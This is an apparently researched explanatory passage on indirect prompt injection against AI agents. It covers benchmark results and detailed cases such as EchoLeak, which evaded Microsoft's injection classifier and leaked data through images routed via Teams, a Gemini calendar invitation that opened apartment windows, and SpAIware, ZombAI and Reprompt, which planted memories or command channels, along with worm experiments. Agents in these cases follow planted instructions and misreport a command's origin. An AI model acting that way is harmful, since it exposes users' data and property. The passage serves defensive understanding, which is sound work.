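Conventional software can usually keep the two kinds of data apart, because it recognises the end of a field only by exact punctuation and neutralises that punctuation when it appears in a user's text. A language model relies on resemblance to the format instead. Imitation records with the wrong punctuation, including symbols with no role in the format, still led GPT-5.2 to give the attacker's answer in 36% to 43% of cases. Completeness mattered more than correct punctuation. Across six models, whole imitation records succeeded 31% to 43% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% for loose fields that did not form a valid record.

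Those figures are for JSON, a common format for exchanging records between programs. On descriptions of web pages, success ranged from 33% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The models all dated from the second half of 2025, and the questions were simple, such as who wrote the first comment.

The attack also worked on real coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. When asked to apply a fix recommended by a project's maintainer, all three ran a command from a stranger whose comment included a fake maintainer comment. They asked the user for approval first, but told the user that the command came from a maintainer. In a different attack, a planted product review led three web-browsing agents to click the wrong button, because the review reused the number the agents used to identify "Buy Now". That attack failed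 against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because Atlas labels buttons at random.

Choi and colleagues compared planted commands with false data in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates email, banking, travel booking and other office tasks. GPT-5.2 followed 0.2% of the benchmark's 935 planted instructions, or about two of them, but 49.1% of the 108 data injections that the researchers added succeeded against it. Training a model to ignore commands in documents seems to give it little protection against false information about where those documents came from.

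The comparison has limits. The researchers wrote the data injections themselves, while the planted instructions were familiar and developers had had time to prepare for them. The full agent test covered only one model. The attacker also has to know the format of the agent's records, which is easy to learn when the agent runs on the attacker's own computer and harder when it runs on a company's server. An independent source of the facts may help. When the security firm Zscaler showed models a fake cryptocurrency site, two rated it as genuine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that none did once they had the real site for comparison.

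### Published results for current models

The 0.2% figure also shows why AgentDojo's original 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. The benchmark's planted instructions no longer distinguish a model that resists injection in general from one that has learned to recognise well-known attacks.

Developers publish very different amounts of evidence on prompt injection. VentureBeat compared their system cards, which report a model's tests and risks. The May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, some after repeated attempts. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, for known attacks on connected services. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta relied on the AgentDojo benchmark. Most of the detailed figures therefore concern Claude, but this reflects how much Anthropic discloses and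 does not mean that Claude is unusually vulnerable.

The best source for comparing developers is a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. Entrants had to make an agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in its final reply to the user. The 464 human entrants, who could change their approach after each failure, made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios involving tools, coding and computer use. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

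The success rate of prompt injection depends as much on the attacks as on the model. Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5% in the competition, but 4.7% on a single try in a different Gray Swan test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That test used attacks the firm considered very strong, while the competition's average includes clumsy and half-finished attempts.

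Anthropic's browser tests for Opus 4.5 used an adaptive automated attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reports that 8.0% of the attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with additional safeguards.

Newer models do better. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model's safety as an agent improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection during coding, computer use and browsing. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. This result is strong, but weaker than the headline suggests. Anthropic chose the scenarios, and even if they were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, a test of this size would still find no vulnerable scenarios about one time in twenty if 2.3% of all such situations were vulnerable.

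Security companies report much higher figures. For *ENT-IPI Bench*, a benchmark from the firm Alice, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight models as workplace agents in 147 attack scenarios from seven industries, and every leading model failed in most of them. PromptArmor claims that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which covers long tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, has the highest attack success rates of any benchmark against leading models from every developer. Both firms sell protection against the risks they measure, and Anthropic sells the model it tests. Still, the results need not conflict. Ordinary office work involves many harmless requests that resemble an attacker's, and a test built around such requests may well be harder than one built around conspicuous commands.

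Published tests differ in their tasks, tools, attacks and number of tries all at once, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference in results is due to the model. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) addresses this problem by studying 14 models with an adaptive method that isolates one variable at a time.

### One try or a hundred

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* tries is

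1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 1% chance per try, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and a 63% chance in 100. A lower rate delays success but does not prevent it. At 0.2% per try, the chance is 18% after 100 tries and 50% after about 350.

Several published tests give results for both one try and many, so they can be compared with this formula. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from that model's system card. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reported the single-try results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Those results come from a benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks prepared in advance. It replaced an older test on which Claude models had nearly reached the maximum score.

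| Model and test | One try | Repeated tries | Expected if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, same test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

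In every row, repeated tries helped the attacker less than the formula predicts, and the gap is widest after 100 or 200 tries. This is probably because each average combines situations with very different success rates. An average of 1% could mean that the attack always works against one setup in a hundred and never works against the rest. In that case, a hundred tries against a randomly chosen setup would still succeed only 1% of the time. Real tests fall somewhere between this extreme and one where every setup is equally vulnerable. The attack succeeds early against easy targets, so further tries are against the hard ones. In one hard case, a restricted coding environment, the attack never succeeded against Opus 4.6, even after 200 tries.

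Attempts can also fail to be independent in a way that helps the attacker. An attacker who learns from each refusal makes better attempts later, so the chance of success per try rises. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which a language model plays the attacker, reads the target's earlier replies and changes its approach between rounds. The target has no memory of those rounds. Attacks succeeded on the first turn only 0% to 1% of the time, so a one-turn test would have made the targets look almost immune, regardless of what happened later.

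At the software company, a stranger who plants a single forum post may get hundreds of tries, one for each question that retrieves it. These tries are far from independent, because the text is the same each time and the model usually is too. If the model reliably recognises that wording as an attack, the hundredth try will probably fail like the first. The stranger could instead plant a hundred differently worded posts, but that would give the moderators a hundred chances to notice him. He also learns little from his failures because he cannot see the assistant's replies, but if the company uses a commercial model, he can open his own account and practise on the same one.

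## How a hijacked answer becomes an action or a data leak

A language model produces only text. If a planted forum post gets the help assistant to write out a customer's record, the record has not yet left the company. Harm follows when software or a person acts on the text. Software may carry out a tool call that sends an email, the support worker's browser may load an image from an address in the answer, or the worker may believe the answer and do what it says.

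NVIDIA's guide *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* gives two conditions for exploiting an AI application. The attacker must be able to get data into the system, and that data must be able to trigger some effect downstream. A planted document that reaches the top K results meets only the first condition.

Some attacks depend on the user's actions. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a conference talk by two NVIDIA security researchers, gives the example of an email planted in a mailbox that Microsoft's Copilot searches. An employee asks Copilot where to find her payroll information. Following the planted instructions, Copilot asks her to sign in again, and she types her password into the chat. The next answer contains what looks like a link to the payroll site, but its address carries her password to the attacker. She would probably have ignored the same request from a stranger,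 but this one came from her employer's own assistant.

### The confused deputy

The software company lets the help assistant read customer records and send email on the support worker's behalf. A stranger on the forum has no such access, but if his post gets the assistant to do both for him, the assistant has become what computer security calls a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

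The records system receives a request from a program that is allowed to read records, and the mail server receives one from a program that is allowed to send mail. Both requests are valid, and neither system can detect that they began with a stranger's forum post. The stranger therefore doesn't need to steal a password or get around a permission check.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) compares the language model to a "suid binary", a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. Such a program is safest when it accepts only a narrow range of input, but a language model accepts almost any text. Deputies can also form a chain, as in the multi-agent version of Chang and colleagues' SSH-key experiment.

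### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can steal data through a confused deputy only if the deputy reads content the attacker could have written, has access to private data, and can communicate outward. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* and warned that an attacker can "easily trick" any agent that has all three. "Easily" is too strong for the newest models, which ignore most planted instructions. But the trifecta describes what an injection can do if it succeeds, regardless of how often that happens.

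The route by which data leaves is often the hardest of the three to spot. An email tool is an obvious route, but so is any tool that fetches web pages, because the address can contain stolen data that the site's owner then reads in the server's log. An image that the browser loads automatically or a link that the user clicks can leak data in the same way. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page posing as an integration guide contained instructions in one-pixel type. These led the model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out by directing a browsing agent to a malicious site.

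A single tool can supply all three parts of the trifecta. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that let a model read public bug reports, open private code and publish proposed changes. A stranger could write the bug report, and the model could leak the private code in a proposed change.

Suppose the software company tries removing one element at a time from its help assistant. It first stops the assistant from reading the forum. The assistant still looks up customer records and sends email, but a stranger's post can't reach it. However, the records include support tickets, and a stranger could become a customer and file one. If the company removes the tickets too, an outsider has no obvious way in, though an employee with permission to edit the help pages still does.

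The second version reads the forum and sends email but has no access to customer records or internal pages, so a planted post can no longer make it leak a customer's details. The post could still make the assistant send phishing links, as the email agents in Chang and colleagues' mailbox tests usually did. The links would come from the company's own address, so customers would have good reason to trust them.

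The third version reads both the forum and the customer records but has no outward channel. It can't send email or fetch web pages, and the support worker sees its answers as plain text without images or links. It can still issue refunds, close tickets and edit records. A planted post might get it to replace a customer's email address with the attacker's. When the attacker later requests a password reset, the company's ordinary login software sends it to him, which gives him the account even though the assistant has leaked no data.

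A company can remove one part of the trifecta and still have a dangerous assistant, because the trifecta is a good test for data theft but a poor one for phishing, unwanted changes and false advice.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot had all three elements. It answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files, internal websites and chat history, and anyone who knows an employee's email address can add to that collection by sending a message. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found a way to get the data out, which they called EchoLeak and reported to Microsoft in January 2025.

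The attack began with an email that had no attachment and looked like ordinary business correspondence. Copilot had to retrieve it later, when answering a question the attacker could not predict. Ravia explains in Aim Labs' own disclosure that the researchers made the email very long so that Copilot would split it into many chunks. Each part began as a guide to a different workplace subject, such as taking leave, and then repeated the attack instructions, in effect giving one attack fragment many trigger fragments. The researchers did not know how Copilot's search worked, so they could not optimise the wording for it. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but does not say how often.

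Microsoft used a classifier to catch prompt injections before they reached the model. The attacker's email got past it by addressing the instructions to the employee and never mentioning AI. Once the email was in the context window, the instructions led the model to pick out the most sensitive information there and put it into a web address belonging to the attacker.

*EchoLeak*, a later academic analysis (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), points out that Copilot could not send email on its own. The data had to leave through the displayed answer, where Microsoft had two more safeguards. One removed links to outside sites, but it recognised only the most common way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and missed another that works just as well. The researchers now had a working attack, but it still required the employee to click the link.

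To remove the click, the researchers had the model write an image instead, because a browser requests images automatically when it displays a page. The second safeguard still limited them, since the browser would load images only from sites that Microsoft had approved. They searched the list of approved sites for one that would forward a request to another address. A service in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, would do this only after the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. A service in Microsoft Teams did it without that step. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the stolen data. Teams was also a confused deputy, because the attacker used its place on the approved list to send the data out.

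The email also told its supposed recipient not to refer to it, so Copilot did not list it as a source. At most, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

"Zero-click" therefore has a fairly narrow meaning here. The employee didn't have to open the email, ask about it or click anything, but she did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The attacker could then get only what was in the context window. According to Ravia, that could include the whole chat history, any documents retrieved for the question, and details loaded in advance, such as her name and her organisation's. This is less than her entire mailbox, but a question about a confidential project could lead Copilot to retrieve both the email and the project's files.

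Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published its advisory for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and Microsoft described it as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker "disclose information over a network".

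Less is public about the repair. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the overlooked type of link, and embedded images, from outside content. They add that Microsoft's patches "reportedly" included options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. These changes make it harder for data to leave, but they don't stop the model from following instructions in an email. Willison found that vendors usually fixed earlier cases the same way, by closing the outward channel. The model's weakness remains, and a new channel can make it dangerous again. Microsoft has since issued *CVE-2026-42824*, an advisory for another command injection in Copilot that could disclose information. It had also already fixed that flaw.

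SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. He adds that organisations using Copilot were very likely at risk until the fix, because their administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack. Microsoft ran both Copilot and Teams, so it was best placed to look for signs of an attack, but outsiders can't verify its account.

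EchoLeak was less novel than Reddy and Gujral suggest when they call it the first known case of a prompt injection "being weaponized" to take data from a production AI system. Rehberger had already used real ChatGPT plugins to extract a summary of an email in 2023, and Willison, in a June 2025 blog post with the same title as Ravia's, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower and more convincing claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or tightly limited what could leak, while EchoLeak had neither restriction.

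### From a calendar invitation to an open window

EchoLeak copied data without changing anything, but planted text can also make an assistant change things, including in the physical world. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants through emails, shared documents and calendar invitations, using only their own accounts. They used an invitation to get Gemini to open the windows, turn on the boiler and switch on the lights in an apartment.

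Gemini had a central model, the orchestrator, which talked to the user and passed tasks to specialised agents for the calendar, email, smart-home devices and other services. To prevent one agent from hijacking another, Google allowed only the orchestrator to start agents and kept each agent's working context private. But the calendar agent had to return its results to the orchestrator, and those results included meeting titles.

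The attacker sent an invitation with instructions in the title. When the victim asked Gemini about his week, the calendar agent returned the title along with the genuine appointments. The instructions told Gemini to wait until he said something like "thanks", as people often do after getting an answer. When he did, the orchestrator called the smart-home agent, which opened the window. The attack required no private data and no way to send data out, so it would have worked on an assistant without the lethal trifecta.

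The attack depended on the victim's settings. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user accepts them. Nassi and colleagues think most people keep the default. The victim also had to ask about their calendar, and even then, Brodt and colleagues note, activation was not guaranteed. The researchers filmed their attacks but reported no success rates, so the films show that the attacks were possible on a real product in early 2025, but not how reliable they were. The Gemini models the researchers describe, 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro, are now several generations old.

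The paper covers 14 outcomes, including deleted appointments, stolen email and a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim. Not all are new demonstrations. The disinformation case comes from earlier work, and the researchers only argue that someone could build a self-spreading version. They rate opening a victim's window as a critical risk, because a burglar could climb through it or someone could photograph the occupant, and rate attacks on the boiler and lights as high risks. They classify 73% of the threats as high to critical, although only ten of the 14 ratings they list, or 71%, fall in that range. The likelihood scores behind these ratings reflect how little skill, equipment and preparation an attack requires, not how often it would succeed.

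The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement printed in the paper, Google says it added user confirmations for sensitive operations such as controlling devices, improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It says that internal tests of the original attacks and many variations confirmed that the defences worked, and that users had these protections before the paper came out. Google also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live products.

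Nassi and colleagues estimated that, with a similar but larger set of defences, the risk from the open window would fall from critical to medium, and the risks from the boiler and lights from high to low. They based these estimates on rescoring the attacks and did not test the defences.

### How much the agent decides for itself

The attack on the windows worked because Gemini's orchestrator could move from a calendar question to a smart-home command. NVIDIA sorts systems into four levels by how freely the model chooses what happens next. Four versions of the help assistant illustrate these levels.

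| Level | How the system chooses its next step | Example | What a planted post could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It makes a single call to one model | Answers from the question alone | Nothing, because the system reads no documents |
| 1 | It follows a fixed sequence | Always retrieves five chunks, then writes an answer | The answer and any later step in the sequence |
| 2 | The model chooses between fixed branches | Retrieves chunks, then either answers or opens a ticket | The choice of branch and everything after it |
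| 3 | The model chooses freely and can repeat or revise steps | Searches, opens records and sends emails until it considers the problem solved | Every tool the agent has |

At level 2, a developer can still list every path through the system. Three yes-or-no decisions give at most 2³ = 8 paths, and the developer can check each one for a point where untrusted text reaches a sensitive tool. A level 3 agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰ possible paths, or nearly ten million. It can also reuse tools, so a post it retrieves at the sixth step can affect how it uses the email tool at the seventh, even if its first email was harmless.

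NVIDIA cautions that more autonomy does not in itself mean more risk, because risk depends mostly on the tools the system uses. A level 3 agent that can only search the product manual can mislead the support worker but do little else. A level 1 pipeline that always emails its answer to the customer can do more harm, despite having far less autonomy. EchoLeak supports this view, because Copilot leaked data without choosing a tool that sends data out. The model only wrote an answer, and the browser then sent the data.

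When an agent does have powerful tools, its freedom also helps the attacker because the agent can correct the attacker's mistakes. Lynch and Harang show a level 3 coding agent trying to install "bad_pands", a stand-in for a malicious software package. The installation failed because the name was misspelled. A fixed pipeline would have stopped at the error, but the agent worked out that the package was really called "bad_panda" and tried again.

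Developers are giving agents more of this freedom. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode lets Claude Code carry out more actions without asking the user first. Asking first is not a complete safeguard either, because agents fooled by false data, like those Choi and colleagues tested, can mislead the users whose approval they seek.

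## How an injection persists, takes new orders and spreads

The email in the EchoLeak attack stayed in the employee's mailbox after Copilot answered her question, so a later question could have retrieved it again. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-dependent persistence, in which the planted document stays in the index and takes effect only when a query retrieves it. In retrieval-independent persistence, the attacker's instructions get into the assistant's long-term memory, which the software adds to the context window in every session, whatever the user asks.

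### Planted documents and planted memories

Suppose the software company gives its help assistant a memory for notes such as "this support worker prefers short answers." A planted forum post might get the assistant to save an order to copy all billing emails to an outside address. That order would stay in the assistant's memory even if a moderator deleted the post the next morning.

Once it is in place, a memory is more reliable than a document. If *r* is the probability that a question retrieves the planted text, and *c* is the probability that the model carries out the instructions when it reads them, the attack succeeds on any one question with probability

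*r* × *c*

If *r* is 2% and *c* is 10% (both invented figures), the forum post works about once in 500 questions. A note in memory is always in the context window, so *r* is 100% and the same instructions work about once in 10 questions.

Retrieval-independent persistence ensures that the model will read the instructions again, but not that it will follow them, so Brodt and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that it "guarantees" reactivation. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in an agent's start-up file, which the software loads at the start of every session, much as it would load a memory. The instructions were still in the file after five restarts in all 90 trials, but the agent carried them out on an average of 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how they had arrived.

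A document in a shared index usually reaches more people than a memory, which normally belongs to one user's account. Any support worker's question might retrieve the forum post. An attacker would therefore prefer the post for reaching many victims and the memory for watching a particular person.

The two also differ in who can remove them. An administrator can delete a document from the index for everyone at once. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* reports that a false memory in ChatGPT stayed until the user deleted it by hand. Its example is a planted memory that stopped the chatbot from working in later chats as well.

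### SpAIware

In 2024 Johann Rehberger planted spyware in ChatGPT's memory, an attack he described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The user asked ChatGPT's Mac application to read an untrusted web page. Text on the page led ChatGPT to save an instruction in its memory to include an invisible image in later answers, with the conversation written into the image's address. As in EchoLeak, loading the image sent the data to the attacker's server. This happened in every new chat and exposed both the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies.

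SpAIware needed a way to write to memory and a way to send data out, and OpenAI blocked only the second. Rehberger had reported the second, which used images, in April 2023. That December OpenAI began checking outgoing addresses in the web version of ChatGPT, but the phone and Mac applications still lacked the check. In May 2024 he reported that web pages could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. OpenAI fixed the Mac application in September 2024, after he sent a demonstration of the whole attack, but web pages could still write memories.

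Writing to memory is an extra step that can fail. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* recounts that when Rehberger first tried it through ChatGPT's browsing tool, the model read his page but did not call the memory tool. The SpAIware text also stopped working in July 2024, until he found a workaround. He published no success rates.

ChatGPT also kept web pages separate from memories by passing browsing to another model, SearchGPT, which could not see the memories. The security firm Tenable got past this by having SearchGPT print instructions addressed to ChatGPT, which then followed them. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* warns that an attacker could put such text in the comments under a popular article and wait for someone to ask for a summary. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published the advisory. In January 2026 another firm, Radware, disclosed ZombieAgent,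 an attack that plants persistent logic in the same memory, according to SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*. Abdullahi, in *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, reports that this particular loophole is now closed.

### New orders after the first injection

The SpAIware memory could only repeat the orders it contained. To change them later, an attacker needs command and control (C2), a channel for sending new orders to a compromised system. Brodt and colleagues say that building this channel from prompts alone requires a system that retains an instruction and fetches outside content. The retained instruction directs the model to a source, and the attacker changes what the model finds there. In their survey of incidents to January 2026, they count only two cases of C2 built this way.

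The earlier one is Rehberger's ChatGPT ZombAI, from October 2024. A user had ChatGPT read a bug report on GitHub, and text in the report led the model to save a memory telling it to look in further GitHub reports for instructions. Rehberger chose GitHub because OpenAI's check on outgoing addresses allowed it. He planned for ChatGPT to look for instructions once a day, but in the demonstration it did so whenever a new chat began. ChatGPT reused saved copies of pages it had already visited, so the memory included a counter that sent it to a new report each time.

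Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* shows ChatGPT receiving the orders. One order changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory. Another had ChatGPT generate a picture of the user from its memories, which by then included a false name and an age of 102. Stealing data through this channel was harder, because GitHub does not let ordinary users see who requested which page. Rehberger found a cloud storage service that OpenAI also allowed and that shows its customers these records.

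He reported the attack to OpenAI in early October 2024. His recommendations included having ChatGPT ask the user before storing a memory and stop calling tools automatically once a chat contains untrusted text. He mentions no fix for the remote control itself in his account.

The other case, Reprompt, began with a link rather than a planted document. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site, and Copilot ran a prompt contained in the link as though the victim had typed it. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes how this prompt got Copilot to fetch an address on the researchers' server and obey the reply. Each reply contained an instruction to send something further, such as the user's location or a summary of the last conversation, and Copilot included the answer in its next request. Because the server could choose each question based on earlier answers, nobody could tell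 from the link what the attacker would take. Microsoft's safeguard against leaking personal data applied only to the first request.

Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) also reported that the theft continued after the user closed the chat. Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw in August 2025, and according to Windows Central (2026), Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026. The flaw was in Copilot Personal and did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

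Reprompt is a borderline case. Brodt and colleagues define persistence as keeping a foothold across sessions and hold that C2 is impossible without it, yet they record Reprompt's persistence as lasting only for the session. On a strict reading of their definition, ZombAI is the only example. In several other incidents they reviewed, the injected prompt only got an agent to run code that installed ordinary malware. The malware then handled the remote control, and clearing the agent's memory would not remove it.

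### Spread between agents, users and applications

An injection can spread within one application, as it did among Gemini's agents. It can also spread to other programs on the same device, to other users of the same kind of assistant, or to a different application that reads what the first one wrote. Brodt and colleagues list AgentHopper, a demonstration from December 2025 that spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories.

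An injection can copy itself only if the compromised model has permission to send or publish its output and a model later reads that output. The help assistant meets both conditions if it posts answers on the forum it retrieves from. If only the support worker sees its answers, a copied instruction goes no further unless she pastes it somewhere.

*Not what you've signed up for* used a mock-up in 2023 to show how an injection could spread by email. When a user asked an assistant to check for new mail, it read a planted message, looked up the user's contacts and emailed each of them the same instructions. However, the researchers had passed the message to the model as a system prompt, which gives text more authority than an email should have.

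Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a fuller version and named it Morris II after the internet worm of 1988. The planted text combines a jailbreak, an instruction to copy the whole text into the reply, and a malicious task. It targets email assistants that use RAG to write replies and add every message, sent or received, to the index. The attacker emails one person, whose assistant stores the message. When a colleague later writes to that person, the assistant retrieves the planted email as context for its answer. The model copies the planted text into the reply, along with addresses and phone numbers from the person's other mail. Once the colleague's assistant stores that reply, that assistant can spread the text in the same way.

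The researchers first tested this with 50 real emails from one author's account. They asked the assistant to answer each of the 25 received emails, with the planted email in the index, and varied K, the number of emails it retrieved each time. These are the results for Gemini Pro:

| Emails retrieved (K) | Chance of retrieving the planted email | Success at copying itself and leaking data | New infections |
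|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | One per 10–20 emails received |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | One per 2–5 |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About one per 10 |

The worm spreads at the rate *r* × *c*. Retrieving more emails raises *r*, the chance that the planted email is among them, but lowers *c*, how faithfully the model copies it. GPT-4 followed a similar pattern. It copied the email perfectly when K, the number of emails retrieved, was at most 10, and succeeded 30% to 50% of the time above that. The retrieval rates are a poor guide to real mailboxes, because the index held only 50 emails and K = 50 returned all of them.

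A revised version from January 2025 used 2,000 messages from 20 employees in the Enron archive. Cohen and colleagues report that the worm compromised a new assistant about once in every five emails the model generated. They call the attack "zero-click" in the same narrow sense as EchoLeak, meaning that nobody has to click anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the worm still depends on an application that indexes and retrieves incoming mail automatically. In the 2024 examples, the infected replies also opened with the copied instructions, so anyone who read a draft before sending it would probably have noticed them.

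Cohen and colleagues built a filter that detects this conspicuous copying by checking how similar a model's output is to its input. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary messages, or three a day for an assistant that writes 200 messages daily. A worm that spreads by recommending a link or a software package has less text to copy, so it might be harder to catch this way.

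### A worm among autonomous agents

Zhang and colleagues tested such a worm on OpenClaw, an open-source agent with more than 40,000 active copies. People run it on their own machines, where it can execute commands and exchange messages with other agents in group channels. The worm first gets an agent to edit its start-up file. The new text makes the agent carry out a malicious task at every restart and pass the worm to other agents it encounters.

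The researchers ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network. They counted a trial as a success only if the text got into the file, the task ran after a restart and the agent then tried to pass the worm on. The worm succeeded in 63% of trials overall, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. It had three attempts at each target, with up to eight conversational turns per attempt. On the first attempt alone, success ranged from 22% to 62%. None of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the figures don't show how well the worm would work against models that resist injection better.

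Success depended more on the route of the attack than on the task. Attacks through add-on packages from OpenClaw's public marketplace succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web links. The figure for packages may be too high, because the researchers list "pre-installed" packages among the scripted parts of the test, and a real agent might refuse to install one.

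Some agents spread the worm without running its malicious task. Kimi-K2.5 stored the worm in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but ran the task in only 48%, often because it blocked the command at restart. In longer tests, capped at five steps from agent to agent, the worm travelled an average of 4.8 steps through packages, 4.1 through links and 3.0 through messages. Each agent reworded the message, and what began as a coordinator's order weakened into a suggestion from a peer.

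To estimate how far this could go, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a model from epidemiology. Suppose each agent meets *k* others per cycle of interaction, each meeting passes on the worm with probability *a*, and operators clean a share γ of infected agents per cycle. The infected share of the population then settles at

1 + ln(1 − γ) / ln(1 + *ka*)

With *k* = 5 and Kimi's 40% success rate, about 95% of agents end up infected if operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, and 37% if they clean half. According to the researchers' formula, the result falls to zero when operators clean two-thirds of infected Kimi agents per cycle, or 81% of infected Minimax agents. This contradicts their conclusion that more frequent cleaning cannot prevent a widespread infection by itself, although few operators could work that fast. The estimate assumes that all the agents run the same model and are equally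 connected, which is unlikely outside a simulation.

Differences between agent frameworks may be less of a barrier to spread than differences between models. Zhang and colleagues adapted the worm to a second framework, Hermes Agent, and report comparable infection rates. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between frameworks in three-step chains, through files the agents keep, without being tailored to each platform.

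### Demonstrations and criminal use

Researchers carried out all of these attacks. Rehberger and Varonis attacked products in public use, so their results are more realistic than those of Cohen and colleagues, who built their own email assistant to avoid releasing a worm. Zhang and colleagues used the real OpenClaw software but simulated the channels between agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, from August 2026, still treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as a worm observed on public email systems.

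In November 2024, someone used prompt injection to make an AI agent called Freysa transfer $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Brodt and colleagues record no persistence, command and control, or spread in that case, because a single conversation was enough.

The lack of known outbreaks is stronger evidence against worms than against spyware, because a worm that copies itself into thousands of emails would be hard to miss, while one false memory that loads an invisible image could go unnoticed for months. Varonis says that security tools on the victim's computer could not detect what Reprompt was taking.

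### Cleaning up

If the software company discovers that its help assistant is sending customer records to a stranger, it should first pause the assistant, because any new session might retrieve the forum post again or act on a memory the post created. Deleting the post is only part of the repair, because it would not remove such a memory.

To find the post, staff need a log of which chunks the assistant retrieved before it sent the emails. They then have to delete both the post's chunks in the index and the original on the forum, or the next indexing run will add the chunks back. Deleting the whole post also removes any forged search result inside it.

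Copies are harder to trace. The assistant may have quoted the post in tickets, summaries or emails that the company also indexes, and other people's assistants may have stored those emails. After a Morris II infection, both the sender's and the recipient's mailboxes would contain the same instructions. A search for the exact wording can miss copies that a model has paraphrased, as agents did in Zhang's trials.

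Memories need a separate check for every user whose session retrieved the post. A memory may share no wording with the text that produced it, so someone has to read each entry and ask where it came from. Rehberger and Abdullahi both advise users to review what their assistants have stored, but a busy support worker might not recognise a plausible false note about where to send billing emails.

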